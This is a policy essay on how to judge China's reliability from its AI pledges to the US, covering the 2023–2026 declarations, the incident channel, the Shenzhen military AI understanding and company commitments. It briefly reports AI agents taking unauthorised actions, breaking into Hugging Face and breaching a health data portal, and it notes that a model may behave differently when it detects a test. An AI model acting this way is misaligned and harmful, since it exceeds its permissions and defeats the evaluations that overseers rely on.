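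Too much temptation makes a case less informative again, because reliable states start to break their pledges too. In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue that a violation is a useful signal only if it separates reliable partners from unreliable ones, so a state that abandons its ally when many others are doing the same should lose less trust than one that does so when few are. They found that governments did form new alliances more readily with states that had defaulted in hard times than with those that had defaulted in easy ones. In the invented example, if a crisis led reliable states to break a deep pledge 40 percent of the time and opportunists 70 percent, a breach would lower the probability that a state is reliable to 36 percent instead of 17.

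Strong punishment also makes the two kinds of state harder to tell apart, because an opportunist that fears punishment will behave well. The tariff model relied on such threats to sustain deep agreements. If the threat raised an opportunist's chance of keeping a deep pledge from 50 to 80 percent, seeing the pledge kept would raise the analyst's estimate that the state is reliable only from 50 to 53 percent. This weak evidence matters a lot if the new agreement has no enforcement, because she would be relying on a disposition that the old case barely tested. It hardly matters if the new agreement carries the same threat, since the state will probably comply whatever its character.

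Nobody knows how quickly old cases lose their value. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed that the effect of backing down faded evenly over ten years, and tried other rates as a check. On their main schedule, a breach in 2021 would keep 60 percent of its weight in 2026. A change of leader or a sudden shift in military power might justify discounting old cases more steeply.

China's failure to order more American aircraft under the Phase One trade deal comes fairly close to meeting all four conditions. But a perfectly reliable government might also have refused to buy the grounded 737 MAX. How much the episode should count against China therefore depends largely on how likely one thinks such a government would have been to refuse.

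## What Chinese AI pledges can and cannot show so far

China's government has made few promises about AI to other governments, and most require very little. The table lists the main ones from 2023 to November 2026, including the unwritten understanding from Shenzhen. The entries in the depth column are judgements, because nobody can observe what either government would have done without the promise.

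| Pledge | Key words | Who made it | Depth | How a breach would come to light | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Governments "resolve to work together" on safe AI | About thirty governments, including both | Very shallow | It names no act that would count as a breach | No |
| Nuclear weapons statement, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Biden and Xi | Shallow now, perhaps deeper in a crisis | A leak or a war | No known test |
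| AI dialogue, September 2026 | "exchange views on risks and benefits" | Both governments | Very shallow | A session fails to take place | Barely |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Both governments | Shallow until something goes badly wrong | One side learns of an incident the other kept quiet | No known test |
| Military AI understanding, November 2026 | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Trump and Xi, according to the US Treasury Secretary | Depends on the wording | A leak or evidence from a battlefield | No known test |

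("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) All five are political commitments, so none creates a legal obligation.

The clearest case of China keeping a promise is its AI dialogue with the United States. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start one. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the Chinese Commerce Ministry says the two sides held the first session about four months later, during trade talks in late September. But McGuire writes that Beijing had long wanted such a dialogue, so keeping the promise only meant doing what it already wanted to do.

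### The Bletchley Declaration and the nuclear statement

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that AI could threaten privacy, fairness and human rights, and that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic. A government that acknowledged these risks and then did nothing about them would not have broken a pledge.

China didn't join the intergovernmental statement at the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, think this suggests limits to the consensus. Staying out wasn't a breach, since signing one declaration doesn't oblige a government to sign the next. It may make China's other signatures slightly more informative, because a government that sometimes declines presumably considers what it signs. China also supported a UN General Assembly resolution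 on AI that year, but such resolutions are recommendations, so its support is very weak evidence of its reliability.

The nuclear statement is more specific. In November 2024 Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Later descriptions make it sound firmer. McGuire writes that the two countries agreed a human would always make the decision, and Siddiqui and colleagues call it an agreement on preventing AI control over such decisions. Affirming a need is weaker than promising to meet it. The statement also leaves open how far a leader may rely on a machine's warning with only minutes to decide.

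There is little sign that either leader wants software to launch nuclear weapons, so keeping the pledge is probably easy for them at present. It could become harder for China than for the United States. A country with a smaller arsenal has more reason to fear that a surprise attack would destroy its missiles or kill its leaders before they could respond, and automatic retaliation is one answer to that fear. But outsiders would probably learn of such a system only through a leak or a war. The absence of any known violation since 2024 is therefore almost no evidence about what China has done.

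### Two texts of the September 2026 agreement

Washington and Beijing published separate texts after the September summit. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and *中美八项成果共识，全球瞩目* (深圳新闻网, a Shenzhen news site, 2026) reprints the eight points that China released.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
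| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

The American and Chinese wording mostly matches, and some of the differences are probably just loose drafting. Loose drafting can still cause trouble, as it does with the date. The American wording, "by November", could mean before 1 November or before the month ends. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said before the end of November, so a session on 20 November would be on time under the Chinese wording and arguably late under the American one.

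The two governments disagree about whether they agreed on a name for the technology. The White House says both sides agreed to call it super intelligence. Mint reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Eight weeks later, the state news agency's English account of the Shenzhen summit still called it artificial intelligence. China had failed to do something it agreed to only if the White House account is right, because on the Chinese account it never agreed to use the new name.

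The name "super intelligence" could matter for the incident channel, because it ordinarily means a system far more capable than people. If a fairly simple program shut down a power station, a government that didn't want to report it could say that no super intelligence was involved.

The Commerce Ministry also places the dialogue inside the two countries' trade consultations, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If a tariff dispute ended those consultations, the AI dialogue could end too. An analyst would then have to decide whether China had abandoned a commitment on AI or had broken off talks with Washington more generally. The risk is real, because in November VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that China had extended its suspension of one set of tariffs by only two months.

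### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent gave the military understanding three different scopes within a few sentences. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

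If a general ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets, that would breach the broadest version, "any military decisions", but not the last one, because a person launched the operation. The broadest version would also forbid the automatic guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, so it's hard to believe that either leader meant it literally.

How much the promise demands also depends on its wording. A rule against letting software start a war would hardly constrain anyone. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. A rule requiring a person in every decision would take away much of that advantage, and would be one of the most demanding promises China has ever made about weapons.

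The Chinese account contains neither rule. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is Xi's own advice about AI in general, and the account doesn't say that Trump agreed to it. Xi had used nearly the same phrase before the meeting, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

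The two leaders also issued a written statement with Vladimir Putin that day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. Its four points include a reaffirmation that nobody can win a nuclear war, but none of them mentions AI. The omission doesn't show that Bessent made up the understanding. Leaders often agree aloud on things their officials haven't drafted, and Russia may not have wanted to join in.

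The American side hasn't been consistent either. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On the same trip, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A Chinese analyst could accurately quote both remarks to argue that Washington had gone back on its word within a day.

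An entry for Shenzhen should therefore record that only one side reported the understanding and that its scope is unsettled. If a Chinese drone fires without human approval in 2028, someone will probably cite Shenzhen as a promise that Beijing broke. Anyone making that claim should first state which of Bessent's three versions they are using and what evidence they have that Xi accepted it.

### The session due in November

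Before the trip, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor the CNBC remarks describe a session of the dialogue, but officials could have held one separately, so these accounts don't settle whether the promised exchange took place. A generous scorer could count the leaders' own conversation about AI, though a stricter one would want a formal session led by He and Bessent.

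Keeping a single shallow pledge, such as holding a meeting on time, would hardly change an estimate of China's reliability. A meeting lets each government learn about the other's technology and look responsible, so a government that planned to cheat on a serious agreement would attend as readily as one that didn't.

A missed session would look more significant, but bad faith might not be the cause. On 16 November, days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Xiao had warned in September against new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. If Beijing postponed a session in protest, the case would be as ambiguous as the gap in the maritime safety talks. Beijing would deserve slightly more credit for holding a session despite the restrictions than for holding one when tensions were lower.

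The content of the next session would be more useful evidence than its date. *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, relays what people close to the Chinese negotiating team told a state media account. They said time had been very short in September, and that next time China wanted to agree on how to grade risks and on which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information. They also wanted China to have a full part in discussions of AI governance. Written rules on reporting would give the incident channel terms that a government could break.

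### When the incident channel becomes a real test

Experts differ on what the channel is for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. An agent that entered a university's server without causing damage would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

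Triolo points out that each government would also need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, Beijing could fail to warn Washington about an escaped model because the company responsible hadn't reported it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report published on the day of the summit, says that the two sides still had to settle the details of the channel.

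A channel is easy to set up but may be hard to use. Suppose a Chinese military laboratory loses control of a model that then spreads to American networks. Reporting this would embarrass Beijing, reveal something about a secret programme and perhaps invite new sanctions. The shallow promise would have become a deep one, because keeping it would require the government to give up something it valued.

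Silence on such a channel is harder to interpret than a report. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a serious incident in a given year, and that a reliable state would report it 80 percent of the time and an opportunist 20 percent. If an observer began by thinking China equally likely to be either, a report would raise the estimated chance that it is reliable to 80 percent. A year without a report would lower it only to 45 percent, because most likely nothing happened. These figures are invented, but the general point should hold. The United States would learn little about China from years of silence unless it discovered an incident through another source and could check whether Beijing had reported it.

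### What companies promised

China's government took part in only some of the Seoul summit, but the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined fifteen other companies there in making voluntary safety commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025.

This promise has a deadline, so anyone can check whether it was kept. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), a review by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Zhipu is not on the list, and neither are Mistral of France and Inflection of the United States, which had made the same promise. An analyst who counts this against Zhipu should also count it against the other two.

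Publishing a framework is also much easier than keeping dangerous models under control. OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on their models during controlled tests, and nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Such incidents don't prove that either company broke its Seoul commitments, which were about managing risks and didn't guarantee that nothing would go wrong. But a scorecard based only on publication would rank both companies above Zhipu, and one based only on known incidents might well do the opposite. (The second scorecard would have a detection problem as well, since the British tests covered American models.)

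Whichever scorecard one prefers, company conduct is indirect evidence about the Chinese state. Zhipu can break a promise that Beijing wants it to keep, or keep one to please foreign customers when Beijing doesn't care either way. Similarly, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, but hardly anyone would describe that as the United States breaking its word to Australia.

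Companies' conduct is better evidence of a state's reliability when the state has promised something about those companies. If Beijing promised to make Chinese developers report dangerous incidents and then let them stay silent, their conduct would be evidence of whether it had kept its promise. As with the CFC-11 factories, though, a single lapse might only mean weak enforcement.

### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

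McGuire calls the 2024 nuclear pledge sensible and important, but he doesn't think it can serve as a template. It didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted to keep, whereas a serious agreement on AI safety would probably constrain China's AI development while China is trying to catch up. At a later panel reported by VOA, he said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He did think dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

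Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, however, told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller system for handling crises. She also acknowledges that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue.

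McGuire seems right that the nuclear pledge predicts little, because a government that gives up an option it doesn't want reveals very little about whether it would give up one it wants. Downs doubts that shallow agreements reliably deepen, which also counts against the hope of starting with small agreements and building on them.

But small agreements can be useful for more than judging a state's character. Officials who have agreed on what counts as a serious incident will know whom to call if one occurs, and they can write a stricter rule later. Xiao argues that most knowledge of advanced AI is in companies and universities, while the authority to handle a crisis is in government. Regular technical meetings could narrow that gap even if they didn't increase trust between the two sides.

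The Cold War record that McGuire cites doesn't settle whether small agreements lead to larger ones. In 1963, within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow signed both the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Someone who believes in small steps could point out that a modest agreement on communication accompanied a real limit on weapons testing. McGuire argues that the crisis frightened both sides into signing the two agreements. If so, the hotline didn't help bring about the test ban, and a US–China incident channel won't lead to limits on AI unless something else changes what Beijing wants.

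### Dong Ting on proof

Dong Ting, also at Tsinghua, would rather not depend on any state's record. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), she objects to the usual advice that governments should build trust before cooperating. She argues that Cold War arms control worked the other way round, with seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections letting each side limit its weapons without relying on the other's good intentions.

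She would do something similar for AI. Before release, independent testers would examine a model's most dangerous abilities, including writing attack code and deceiving people. After release, records that nobody can secretly alter would show which model ran and what it did. Developers could use cryptography to prove certain facts about a system to outsiders without handing over its data or weights, the numbers that make the model work.

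Dong treats the two governments' suspicions as symmetrical. Beijing suspects that safety tests built around American companies' closed models serve those companies, while Washington finds little reassurance in a Chinese safety pledge that outsiders can't verify, however sincere it is. The point about verification is a notable concession from a scholar at a leading Chinese university, though she can't commit her government to accept inspectors. She is also not neutral, since much of her article accuses Washington of using the language of safety to protect American firms and keep competitors out.

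She also concedes that verification has several limits. The tools and benchmarks are at an early stage, and governments would still argue about where to draw the red lines and whose test data to use. Models are opaque, developers update them quickly, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. She concludes that a one-time certificate is not enough and that checks must be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

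Dong's article pays less attention to the problem that tests and records cover only the models a developer declares. They would show whether a company had been honest about a product on sale in Shanghai, but might show nothing about a second model in a military data centre. David Sacks's complaint that Washington can neither trust China nor verify its conduct applies most strongly to that second model. Dong's proposals could still reduce governments' reliance on reputation, and they would produce conduct that a sceptic could check, which China's AI record now lacks.

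### What an informative pledge would look like

A pledge is informative about a state's reliability if keeping it requires the state to give up something it values, the other side can check whether the state kept it, and it sets a deadline for the state to act. Few of China's existing AI pledges have even two of these features. How informative the possible pledges below would be depends heavily on their details.

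| Possible pledge | Would keeping it cost anything? | Could the other side check? | Is there a date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold another session by March 2027 | Almost nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Require companies to report serious incidents to their government by July 2027 | Some political effort and company resistance | Yes for the rule, partly for enforcement | Yes |
| Warn the other side within 72 hours of losing control of an advanced model | A great deal if the incident is embarrassing | Only if it hears of the incident some other way | Yes, once an incident occurs |
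| Let independent testers examine named abilities before each public release | Delay and some loss of secrecy | Yes for released models, no for secret ones | Yes, at each release |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launches | Perhaps a military option in a crisis | Hardly | No |

The domestic reporting rule may be the best place to start. It is moderately demanding, and an outsider could see whether China had issued it on time. It would also make the 72-hour warning possible, because a government would be more likely to hear of an incident in time to pass it on.

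A demanding pledge that nobody can check would add little to the record. China's 2015 promise not to steal companies' trade secrets by hacking has this weakness, since a fall in detected intrusions may not mean a fall in hacking. A pledge can also be too demanding to be informative, like the impossible parts of the Phase One targets. Almost any government would refuse or fail to halt all advanced AI training within a month, so China's refusal or failure to do so would reveal little about its reliability.

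The International Monetary Fund asks borrowers to take the difficult steps first, and the same approach would suit these pledges. China would receive advanced chips, for example, only after issuing the reporting rule and admitting the testers. The same should apply to Washington's promises in return, since Chinese officials have the same reasons to want evidence that the United States is reliable.

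The two governments could make their vague promises more precise by putting the Shenzhen understanding in writing, because they would then have to choose between "any military decisions" and "major military actions". They could do this when their militaries sign a memorandum on crisis communication, which they agreed in September to do as soon as possible, or at the G20 summit in Florida in December, which Xi plans to attend.
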